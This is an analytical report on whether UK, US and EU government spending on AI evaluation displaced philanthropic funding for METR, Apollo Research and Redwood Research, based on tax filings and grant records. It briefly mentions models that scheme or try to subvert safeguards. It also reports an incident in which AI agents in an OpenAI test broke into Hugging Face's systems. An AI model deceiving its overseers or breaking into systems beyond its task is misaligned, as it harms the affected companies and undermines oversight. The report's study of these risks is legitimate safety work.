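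Figures that the funder published later allow a rough check. Berger put spending on agent benchmarks at roughly $25 million in 2024, which is about 54% of the $46 million total given for the technical safety team that year in the CEO's letter. The $25 million leaves out any evaluation grants made outside the benchmark call, and may include some that the team approved in late 2023. Evaluation therefore probably accounted for between half and two-thirds of the technical safety budget in the first full year after the UK began spending.

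Other totals are much larger because they cover more kinds of work. The broadest in scope come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical grants on the public list, with part of the year missing | $28m | – | – |
| All giving by the technical safety team | $46m | $157m | – |
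| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |

Field-building, which means training programmes, courses, career grants and events, accounts for much of the gap between the second and third rows. The $19 million for evaluation is 11% of $168 million, but that share reflects the choice of total more than the funder's priorities.

The 2025 totals don't show how much went to evaluation. If the technical team spent $25 million on it, as in 2024, evaluation's share of the portfolio fell from 54% to 16%. Keeping the share at 54% would have required about $85 million. Any amount between the two would mean that evaluators received more money but a smaller share of the portfolio, which could accurately be described as either growth or a move away from evaluation.

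The public grants list would narrow the range but not settle it. Berger warned that the list is increasingly inaccurate because it generally omits money that the organisation directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors accounted for about 15% of its funds across all causes in 2024, and over $200 million of just over $1 billion in 2025.

The grants Coefficient Giving highlighted in 2026 are mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking. Redwood Research received more than $70 million over two years. The largest grant, $160 million, is roughly two years of UK AISI's planned budget. It went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, who was one of the state's most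 senior scientists and advised on the 2025 call while at UK AISI. Researchers had moved the other way in 2023, when the state recruited them from donor-funded organisations.

Coefficient Giving attributes the growth to rapid progress in AI and the possibility that far more powerful systems will arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. It doesn't mention government spending on evaluation as a reason to give more or less.

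Coefficient Giving did not foresee how much its own giving would grow in 2026. In a March letter, its CEO warned that AI grants might not increase dramatically that year. By the autumn the organisation expected to commit over $1 billion, and it had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025. To estimate what it would have given without UK AISI, a researcher would need to predict its giving much more accurately than its CEO did over six months.

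### The objection that evaluation took too much

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* criticizes the 2024 pattern. Excluding evaluation, it puts technical safety grants at $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83% in two years. It argues that evaluation may show very clearly when dangerous systems arrive without preventing anyone from building them or causing anyone to act. Some campaigners for stricter regulation go further, saying that tests achieve little unless the law requires companies to act on them, and that the popularity of evaluation draws people and money away from efforts to pass such laws.

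One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers replied that test results can themselves create the will to act, because people who see what a model can do and how quickly models are improving may put more effort into costly or inconvenient safeguards. This is plausible, but it depends on someone responding to the results. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen concede part of the objection. They class evaluation as work that makes risks visible and write that reducing those risks also takes safeguards, a view that the $40 million call put into practice.

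The size of the fall is also doubtful. Subtracting $25 million for benchmarks from the technical team's $46 million leaves $21 million for other work in 2024, about twice the post's projection. That is about two-thirds below the post's figure for 2022, although the two numbers may not cover exactly the same grants. Evaluation grants can hardly have caused the $18.7 million of the decline that had already happened by the end of 2023, when the benchmark call was only weeks old.

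Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the organisation, offered another explanation for the low spending: a shortage of grantmakers. He also wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. On this account, evaluation did not take money from other research, because the organisation lacked staff rather than money. Evaluation may still have taken staff time, since a small team that spends months on one large call for proposals has less time to find and assess other projects.

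A shortage of staff still limited Coefficient Giving's grantmaking as its budgets grew. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by its staff, explains that they closed a call for proposals so they would have time to find founders who could fill gaps in the field. Those gaps appear to include specialised third-party auditors. If so, the funder still saw too few independent evaluators years after governments began paying for tests.

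A different complaint is that benchmarks speed up AI development by giving developers a target. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* cites a $1,045,620 grant to Princeton University for a benchmark of software engineering tasks, led by a researcher whose stated goal is to build intelligent agents. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk before launching the 2023 call and judged that the benefits outweighed it. The complaint is about whether the grants did good, and it would apply equally to government-funded benchmarks.

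### How another funder's dollar can unlock more

Open Philanthropy's appeal for more donors describes the opposite of crowding out. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source. When a grantee reaches that limit, Open Philanthropy cannot give more until someone else does, so each dollar from another funder lets Good Ventures give about one more. Open Philanthropy has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

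The size of the effect depends on the limit. If a grantee accepts at most a share c of its income from one funder, each extra dollar from elsewhere lets that funder add c/(1 − c) dollars. This is one dollar if the limit is one half, 67 cents if it is 40%, and 50 cents if it is one third.

Government money could have the same effect if the grantee counts it as income from another source. Suppose an evaluator wants a budget of $10 million and receives $3 million from other donors. Coefficient Giving is willing to pay for the rest, but the evaluator accepts no more than half of its income from Coefficient Giving.

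| Government money | Coefficient Giving's gift | Evaluator's income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3m | $6m |
| $1m | $4m | $8m |
| $2m | $5m | $10m |
| $3m | $4m | $10m |
| $4m | $3m | $10m |

The first $2 million from the government attracts another $2 million from the foundation. After that, the evaluator has all the money it wants, and each further government dollar replaces a philanthropic one. Government funding can therefore attract the foundation's money in one year and displace it a few years later, even if neither the foundation nor the evaluator has changed its mind.

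Several things could prevent this. The government has to pay the evaluator directly, since government spending on free software and in-house testing does not add to the evaluator's income. A contract pays for less of the evaluator's own research than a gift of the same size. An evaluator that limits its dependence on one foundation may limit its dependence on the state for the same reason, especially if it wants to be free to criticise a government institute.

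Open Philanthropy makes its argument about private donors and gives no example of a government grant allowing it to make one of its own. It was also trying to persuade those donors to give, so it had a reason to stress how much their money would achieve. The argument is strongest for policy groups, whose credibility depends on who funds them, but an evaluator that promotes itself as independent has a similar concern. If the mechanism operates, the evaluator's accounts should show gifts from its main funder rising with its public income while it is short of money, and falling once it has enough.

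## METR: a nonprofit evaluator supported by donors and governments

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how much AI agents can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, which the UK taskforce named as a partner in 2023. According to Wikipedia's *METR*, Elizabeth Barnes formed the team after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and it became an independent organisation in December 2023, a month after the UK opened its institute. It now takes money from both donors and governments, so its accounts are an obvious place to check whether government funding crowded out donations.

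### One year of accounts

METR's accounts cover too short a period to show a trend. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center and did not file its own tax returns, so it has no separate public income figure for the years before the British government began spending on AI evaluation. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces US tax data, lists only one METR filing, for 2024.

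| METR in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $13,603,035 |
| Sales of services | $0 |
| Investment income | $36,120 |
| Total revenue | $13,639,155 |
| Expenses | $8,234,524 |
| Surplus | $5,404,631 |

In the first full year after the UK institute opened, METR had a surplus large enough to cover about eight months of its costs. It reported no revenue from services, which suggests that no government or company bought an evaluation from it that year. It could still have received a government grant, because US tax forms count those as contributions.

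Some of the revenue may not have been new money. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page on a website for fundraisers, names three organisations that made grants to METR in 2024: the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest grant was just over $4.5 million, a third of METR's revenue. Impala does not say who made it. If it was the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent, it may have been passing on money that donors had given in earlier years for the team's work. The three grants add up to less than $5 million, so at least $8.6 million came from other sources.

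### The Audacious award

METR announced its largest known gift in October 2024. The Audacious Project, a funding collective based at the conference organiser TED, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, about $17 million of this was for METR, roughly twice what it spent in 2024. METR describes the award as its first institutional-scale funding.

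The collective includes the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. Its other awards that year went to causes such as forensic anthropology in Argentina and the Great Barrier Reef. Most of these funders do not specialise in AI, so the award probably brought new money into AI evaluation rather than just moving it between AI safety groups.

Government spending may have helped attract that money. RAND, like METR, had been a partner of the UK taskforce, so both organisations in Canary already had a government's endorsement. METR also said it would use the award partly to help governments run its tests, which only makes sense if governments have people able to run them. But the announcement does not give public spending as a reason for the award. METR had also worked with leading AI companies by then, and a funder could have learned of its reputation from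 them.

Twelve days after the announcement, the British government awarded the £2.3 million contract to administer its fund for outside evaluations. According to Contracts Finder, the institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The Audacious funders had already made their decision, so they can't have been responding to that contract, but they could have been responding to the institute itself, which had been open for nearly a year.

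The award will also make METR's later accounts harder to interpret. The $17 million exceeds METR's entire revenue for 2024, so at least part of it must appear in other years' accounts. If revenue drops after the whole award has been counted, the cause may be the end of one large grant rather than a loss of interest among donors.

### Who supports METR now

METR lists several kinds of supporter besides the Audacious Project:

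- foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation
- pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine gifts from many donors
- individuals, including some from the trading firm Jane Street
- donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the UK's AI Security Institute.

The list does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others", so it may be incomplete. If neither is a major supporter, we can infer little about METR's income from the changes in Coefficient Giving's grants after 2023. One link between Coefficient Giving and METR is Ajeya Cotra, who announced Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks in 2023 and now works at METR.

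Private donors can also displace one another. When METR appealed for money on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reply suggested that it was probably not the best choice for individual donors. The reply pointed out that many large grantmakers can give only or mainly to ordinary charities such as METR, so individuals might do more good by supporting political advocacy groups that those grantmakers can't fund. The reasoning is the same as in crowding out, but with foundations in place of the state. A small donor who stopped giving to METR after 2023 might have been responding to government money, but might equally have been responding to the $17 million from the Audacious Project.

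### A British grant of unknown size

METR says that donations fund its work and lists the UK institute among its donors, which suggests that the British money is a grant and not a payment for services. It separately describes its income from the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable AI models, as coming from a contract. Under that contract, METR gives technical help with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The contract provides a small part of METR's income and probably began after the period covered by the 2024 accounts, which show no sales of services.

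Neither METR nor the UK institute appears to have published the amount or date of the British grant. Confidentiality may be one reason, because METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects its six levels of secrecy cover.

The institute's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, it offers universities and non-profits in any country between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. There is no public evidence that METR received one of these grants. The largest grant would be roughly $250,000, or about 3% of METR's 2024 spending.

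A grant of that size might not appear in public spending records. DSIT publishes a monthly list of its payments over £25,000, but the Challenge Fund normally pays in monthly instalments after the work is done. If a £200,000 grant were paid evenly over eight months or more, no instalment would exceed the threshold.

The fund also tries to avoid paying for work that donors would have supported anyway, by asking applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". If applicants answer honestly, this protects donors' existing projects from displacement. But it is hard to enforce because an evaluator can submit a planned project that has no donor yet and use its unrestricted donations for something else.

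The British government has bought work close to METR's speciality from other organisations. For example, DSIT gave Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract. Whether METR was among the other bidders is not public.

### What METR will not accept

METR refuses money from AI companies, whether as donations or as fees for assessing their models, but it accepts free access to models and what it calls "significant" free tokens. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and companies normally charge by the number used. An agent working on a long task can use many tokens, so getting them free spares METR a real cost. The free tokens are probably not part of the $13.6 million, because nonprofits don't count donated services as revenue on US tax forms.

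METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. In the forum appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as employees' donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

The new rule excludes donors who are unusually likely to care about METR's work, because they understand the technology and many have grown rich from it. At METR's 2024 revenue, the old limit would have allowed them to give up to about $6.8 million a year. The amount they actually gave is not public, so the loss could be far smaller. The rule also covers gifts made "at the direction of" an employee, which prevents employees from giving through an intermediary such as a community foundation. An employee who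 gives to a pooled fund without choosing the recipients may still be able to support METR indirectly.

This makes crowding out harder to detect. If METR's private donations fell after it changed the rule, the fall could look like a response to government funding even though METR had turned the donors away. The rule could also lead METR to seek more government funding to replace the lost donations, in which case the fall in private funding would have caused the rise in public funding.

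### Is government money any safer?

METR says it relies on independent donors mainly because they let it choose the research it thinks most promising and help to keep its findings accurate. It also argued in the appeal that it needs people who could otherwise work at AI companies, because the companies' arguments for the safety of their models are becoming more complex. METR has to compete with the companies' salaries, so a shortage of donations limits whom it can hire. Its pay was modest by the industry's standards, and none of the staff listed in its 2024 filing received more than about $275,000, even counting money from a related organisation.

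The case against funding from AI companies is that a developer could stop paying an evaluator whose reports delayed a release. Governments usually have a less direct interest in what an evaluator finds.

Governments have other interests, however. The UK institute is part of DSIT, which also wants British businesses and public services to use AI, so a report that a widely used model was dangerous could embarrass ministers. The institute also tests many of the same models as METR, so if METR found a danger the institute had missed, METR would have to criticise one of its own funders. The European AI Office, by contrast, enforces rules on AI companies, so it might welcome evidence that supports its decisions.

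| Supporter | What METR receives | How the supporter could influence METR |
|---|---|---|
| Private donors | Most of its income | By stopping their gifts |
| UK AISI | A donation of unpublished size | By setting conditions or ending its support |
| European AI Office | A small contract | By deciding what help it pays for |
| AI companies | Free tokens and access to models | By refusing access |

The terms of funding also affect how much control METR has over its work. A gift through METR's donation page is unrestricted, so METR can spend it on any part of its work. A Challenge Fund grant pays for an agreed project, and the recipient has to report on milestones and attend regular progress meetings. A contract gives the government still more say over the work. A small amount of public money on such terms is unlikely to change METR's conclusions about a company, but if public money grew to half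 the budget, it could change which questions METR studies.

METR may depend on outsiders more for access to models than for money. It cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, which donors cannot buy. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that evaluators needed formal commitments on access and that it did not yet have any. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR has since thanked four companies for allowing more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, though that access was still voluntary. Governments could help without funding METR, by negotiating access or requiring it by law.

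### What donors paid for in August 2026

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the incident about six weeks later, on 26 August. According to its full title, it covers the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration".

To study those things, METR would have needed records of what the agents did and wrote, and OpenAI was the obvious source for most of them. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among its risk assessments and says that METR takes no compensation for this work but that OpenAI has given it access and tokens.

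Donors were therefore paying for a team that could start work quickly and did not have to charge OpenAI. Government money tied to milestones agreed in advance would have suited this work poorly, because nobody could have planned for the incident. A government institute with its own staff, such as UK AISI, might have done the same analysis if it had the records. Its report would have carried official authority, but UK AISI works closely with OpenAI on testing. For a donor who wants a second opinion from outside both industry and government, it is only a partial replacement for METR.

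### The pattern METR fits

METR fits the pattern that theory predicts when public money attracts donations. A government chose it as a partner, a new group of funders then gave METR its largest known gift, and the same government later became a donor. METR also still asks for donations on its website.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation. It said the number of audits it did itself would depend partly on whether governments wanted to use outside auditors or do the work in-house. If governments took over routine audits, METR could spend more of its donations on developing better tests. Its total income might not change, but donors would be paying for different work.

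But donors had other reasons to give after 2023. AI agents became much more capable, which made METR's work more urgent, and METR became better known through its own research. It found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, and it says this finding became "central to forecasts" of AI's effects. A donor impressed by that result might have given just as much if the UK institute had never existed.

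More tax returns would help, because a full US return separates government grants from other contributions, but some crowding out could easily go undetected. If METR received the largest possible Challenge Fund grant and its donors cut their gifts by the same amount, the loss would be about 2% of its 2024 revenue, far too little to notice beside a $17 million award. A larger loss could come from donors who never gave to METR because they thought UK AISI's own staff had the work covered, and that loss would not appear in METR's accounts.

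## Apollo Research and Redwood Research: two cases that could look like crowding out

Apollo Research and Redwood Research both worked with the UK taskforce in 2023, as METR's predecessor did, but their finances then diverged from METR's. Apollo stopped being a non-profit in January 2026, and Redwood's reported revenue fell by more than 99% in 2024. Most of the details point to causes other than donors leaving because the government had entered the field, though the timing would fit that explanation.

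### Apollo's donors

Apollo tests AI models for "scheming", which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $1,535,480 for startup costs in June 2023, according to the funder's *Apollo Research*. At the time, Apollo planned to study how to tell whether a model is safe and whether it is deceiving people. Open Philanthropy later gave it another $2,178,700 for general support.

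Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Apollo two months after the British government announced its £100 million. The second grant was 42% larger, but neither has a published duration, so yearly giving may have risen or fallen.

Until 2026 Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages donations for a project. Apollo therefore has no tax return like METR's that would show whether donations were falling before it changed its legal form.

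### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The main reason it gave was that the market for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to serve at scale as a non-profit. It also argued that safety research and tools were so far behind the risks that the response had to become much larger.

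The investment firm 50Y led the company's seed round, an early investment in a young business. Apollo did not publish the amount, but it said investors offered more than it wanted to take. The money is for a separate product team that is building tools to monitor AI agents, starting with agents that write code. Apollo also said it would keep evaluating models with leading AI companies and spend more on research.

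Apollo did not mention governments or reluctant donors among its reasons for converting. That is weak evidence against crowding out, because a company announcing a successful investment round has little reason to add that donations were falling. The timing of the idea is more informative. Apollo says it had publicly discussed a possible conversion since its launch in 2023 and had been open about it with foundations. Donors were only starting to support it then, so the idea can't have begun as a response to their leaving.

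Government could still have contributed indirectly by raising developers' demand for outside tests. To show this, a researcher would need evidence that developers bought tests because of government pressure and that foundations gave less because Apollo had paying customers. There seems to be no public evidence of either.

Apollo reports growing demand for its evaluations and says it is investing more in them. That makes it unlikely that Apollo turned to monitoring products, which UK AISI does not sell, because the institute's own testing had left it less evaluation work.

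Apollo expects philanthropy to keep covering part of the cost of its governance work and some of its research. Customers are probably least willing to pay for these, so donors may fund a narrower part of Apollo's work as customers pay for the rest. A foundation that gives to a company also has to make sure its grant pays for charitable work rather than enriching shareholders, which may put some funders off. Donations to Apollo could therefore fall from 2026 for reasons unrelated to UK AISI.

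Some of the earlier donations will stay in the field. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The non-profit's plans are unsettled, but Apollo says it will spend its remaining funds on its mission, for example by helping to build the field of evaluation. The non-profit could become a small funder of other evaluators, though Apollo has not said how much money it has left.

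### Apollo as an independent check

METR refuses payment from AI companies, but Apollo plans to sell its monitoring tools, first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. These may include developers whose models it tests, and Apollo could then lose a customer over an unfavourable report. It also has an incentive to report that models scheme, since such evidence helps to sell tools for catching them. The two pressures don't cancel out, because the first applies mostly to findings about a particular customer's model and the second to general warnings.

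Apollo has still warned publicly about AI risks since taking investment. In a September 2026 post about testifying to the US Senate, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, warned that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. But that warning is general and compatible with selling such tools. A damaging report on a named customer's model would be better evidence of independence, and Apollo's recent principles for embedded evaluation do call for public reports.

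To protect its purpose, Apollo has reserved two board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI, who now holds one of three seats. The other reserved seat is the sixth, so mission directors would have one vote in five on a board of five and two in six on a board of six.

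In each case the other directors can outvote them. Apollo promises further safeguards, but its announcement mentions no veto. A mission director can still see what the company is doing, argue against it, and resign publicly if the argument fails. This is useful but gives an outsider less assurance than METR's refusal to take the money. A donor who wants an evaluator without commercial ties now has one fewer to choose from, which could increase donations to those that remain.

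### Redwood's revenue

Redwood Research studies safeguards meant to keep working even if an AI model tries to get around them. Its funding is less direct evidence about crowding out in evaluation than METR's or Apollo's, because much of its work is on these safeguards rather than on testing finished models.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reported that Redwood's revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The tax data in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm these figures.

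| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $13,904,248 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $12,049,894 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $10,036,347 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

The newsletter also described Redwood as burning through its assets, reporting a fall from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The fall took one year, and spending explains only part of it. According to Siviq, a site that reproduces the 2024 return line by line, Redwood's debts fell by $3.6 million that year. Its net assets (assets minus debts) fell by $1.8 million, after a $1.1 million accounting adjustment in its favour. Its cash and savings rose from $5.6 million to $6.1 million.

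The newsletter suggested that revenue might have fallen because of a deliberate decision by a funder, the end of a grant cycle or a change of priorities. Together, the filings and grant records make the end of a grant cycle by far the most likely explanation.

### How one large grant can empty the following years

Redwood uses accrual accounting, under which a charity normally records a gift when the donor commits to it. Suppose a donor promises a charity $9 million over three years, with no conditions. The charity records all $9 million as revenue in the first year and nothing in the next two, even if the donor pays $3 million each year. A reader who saw only the revenue would think the donor had left.

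Redwood's 2022 accounts seem to contain a grant of this kind. That August, Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million to cover 18 months. Subtracting that from the year's contributions leaves $1,274,000, which closely matches the "nearly $1.3 million" that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*. Redwood therefore almost certainly recorded the whole grant in 2022, although more than two-thirds of the 18 months fell after 2022.

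In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Redwood a further $5.3 million for general support. It also gave $3 million for a shared office in Berkeley that Redwood ran at the time (Open Philanthropy, *Constellation*). Together these made up $8.3 million of Redwood's $9.4 million in contributions that year.

By the end of 2023, donors had yet to pay only $75,586 of what they had promised Redwood. It began 2024 with $5.6 million in cash and spent about $2.2 million that year, excluding a transfer of about $680,000 to Constellation. At that rate, its cash would have lasted two and a half years without another gift. The 18-month grant was due to run out around the start of 2024, but the $5.3 million grant alone could cover more than two years of spending. Redwood reported no fundraising costs for 2024, which is consistent with not needing to ask for money, although a group that raises money by talking to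 a few grantmakers may never record such costs.

Part of the fall also reflects funding that is now recorded under Constellation instead of Redwood. Constellation became a separate organisation in 2023, and Redwood's co-founder and former chief executive now runs it, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Redwood transferred to Constellation a $4,341,360 grant that Redwood could spend only on Constellation, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*. Open Philanthropy later gave Constellation $3.2 million directly, which would probably have appeared in Redwood's accounts before the split.

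Redwood also shrank. Intellispect, another site that reproduces tax data, lists 38 employees at the end of 2022, and Redwood reported six in its 2024 filing. Constellation had 13 employees in 2023, so the split explains only some of the difference. Four of the technical staff named in Redwood's 2023 return left between June and November of that year.

The UK taskforce was hiring in those months, and its early team included people with experience at Redwood. There is no public evidence that any of these four joined it. If government recruitment did help to shrink Redwood, it would have reduced Redwood's need for donations without changing any donor's willingness to give. That would be a real effect of government spending, but Redwood's accounts would look the same if staff had left for other reasons.

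### Looking for crowding out at Redwood

Redwood did not depend on government money, and its accounts don't show public funding replacing donations. Its 2024 return lists no government grants and no income from services. In 2023 it earned $343,734 from services, so the taskforce can't have paid it more than that in fees, and some of that income may have come from tenants of the shared office.

A funder could also have decided that UK AISI was covering the work, even if the institute paid Redwood nothing. The best evidence for this would be a rejected application or a final grant that mentioned the government. Open Philanthropy sometimes announces that it is ending its support. In October 2023, it gave the Center for AI Safety, another of the taskforce's partners, an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to cover about a year of operations. The grant page does not mention government spending as a reason.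 Open Philanthropy did not describe any of its grants to Apollo or Redwood as exit grants.

Redwood's main funder also resumed its support. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood for work with outside researchers, which Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, dates to May 2025. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant was more than $70 million over two years, nearly three times the roughly $25.4 million in general support that Open Philanthropy gave from 2021 to 2023. The earlier total includes $9.42 million in four early grants that Open Philanthropy reports. The funder is unlikely to have increased its support this much if it thought the government had made Redwood unnecessary.

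The later grants do not prove that government had no effect in 2024. Without UK AISI, Open Philanthropy might have encouraged Redwood to expand sooner and paid for it. But Redwood's reserves are enough to explain the gap, and Open Philanthropy was well placed to know about them. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was on Redwood's board until November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who launched Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks, was a Redwood director until August 2024. Donors were also still funding the field in 2024, when METR received $13.6 million in contributions.

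### Redwood's research at UK AISI

Redwood's research did reach the British government. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy credited Redwood with pioneering safeguards against AI models that try to subvert them, and said this work was "now taking place at institutions like the UK AI Security Institute".

This could mean that the government took over the work, so Redwood did less of it and donors stopped funding it. Or the idea may have spread, so that Redwood and UK AISI now both work on it. Research spreads more easily than testing because a second test of the same model may largely repeat the first. If Redwood publishes a method, UK AISI can try it on other models or improve it, and Redwood can build on the results.

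Open Philanthropy's behaviour fits spread much better than absorption. In the same article, it called this one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe and appealed for more donors to AI safety. Redwood received its largest known grant the next year. Its careers page also lists openings for technical staff, which it would not need if it were handing its work to the state.

The government may have absorbed some donor-funded work by hiring researchers with experience at Redwood, since taxpayers then began paying for expertise that donors had helped to develop. Many foundations would count this as a success, because they can fund research that is too new for a government to back and then leave the state to expand it. A foundation with that strategy would next move its money to a newer idea, but Redwood's main funder instead gave more to Redwood, where the idea had started.

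The institute's interest may even have helped Redwood raise money. Open Philanthropy included the institute's adoption of the work among the successes it described to other donors, but it never said this was why it supported Redwood.

If government spending did displace donations for this kind of research, the people most likely to have missed out on funding are those who wanted to start similar groups after 2023. A grantmaker might have told them that Redwood and UK AISI already covered the subject. Foundations rarely publish rejected applications, so checking this would require asking the applicants or seeing the grantmakers' records.

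## Grants that help nonprofits supply the US institute and the EU AI Office

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It is much smaller than its British counterpart. The EU AI Office has gained legal powers over AI companies but lacks the staff to test everything it is responsible for. Both need outside help, and in early 2026 a group of donors paid several nonprofits to provide some of it.

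### The American budget

Congress let NIST spend "up to $10 million" on the institute in the 2024 financial year, which Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called a down payment. NIST received no extra money for it. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024) says the agency took the sum out of a research budget that had just shrunk from $890 million to $857 million.

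That July the institute won another $10 million from a federal fund for modernising government technology (GSA, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). This was a one-time grant. Haley Stevens, a member of Congress, said that she and a colleague had asked for a further $10 million in regular funding but had not got it (FedScoop, *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*).

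CAISI's regular budget has not grown since. It received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for more, gives the same figure. Congress reserved at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2026, but CAISI could again receive at most $10 million of it, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

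| Financial year | Money for the US institute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10m from NIST's existing funds | Enacted |
| 2024 | $10m from the modernisation fund | One-time award |
| 2025 | $10m | Received |
| 2026 | Up to $10m | Enacted |
| 2027 | $27m or $28m | President's request |
| Each year under a House bill | $20m | Proposed |
| Each year under an amendment to that bill | $100m | Withdrawn |

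The 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the new total at $27 million, apparently because it leaves out $947,000 of routine adjustments. Congress had approved neither figure by November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill (2026) was still a draft, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

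A federal budget of $10 million a year can't have displaced much philanthropic funding. Even if every federal dollar had replaced a dollar of donations, the loss would be less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security in 2026. The loss would have been easier to notice in 2024, when Coefficient Giving spent about $25 million on agent benchmarks.

### Did American evaluators keep more of their donors?

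The UK institute's planned £60 million for 2026/27 is seven to eight times CAISI's budget at recent exchange rates. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six and the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. If public money displaced donations, American evaluators should have kept more of their donor support than British ones.

The few known cases fit this prediction. METR and Redwood Research, both American, have received large gifts since 2023, while Apollo Research, which started in London, turned to investors. But Apollo had the idea of becoming a company before the UK institute existed. Apollo is also the only sizeable British evaluator in the comparison, so the result depends on a single decision by its managers.

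The same foundations fund British and American evaluators, so British spending can affect donations to both. The comparison assumes that it affects only donations to British ones, a deeper problem that more cases would not fix. Suppose a foundation gives $5 million each to an evaluator in London and another in California. The UK government then spends so much on testing that the foundation wants to give evaluators $4 million less in total. If the foundation cares only about how much testing the world gets, it has no reason to take the whole $4 million from London, and it might cut each grant by $2 million. Both evaluators would then receive $3 million, and a researcher comparing them would find no crowding out.

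American evaluators can also take British money themselves, as METR has, so they can't serve as a group that British spending left untouched.

Donations to American AI safety groups rose steeply between 2024 and 2026 while CAISI's regular funding stayed at $10 million, so growth in US government spending on AI evaluation can't have attracted them. British or European spending might have, and so might the legal duties that governments were creating.

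CAISI may also be a weaker substitute for an independent evaluator than its British counterpart is. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. A donor who wants test results made public therefore has little reason to give less to independent evaluators because CAISI exists.

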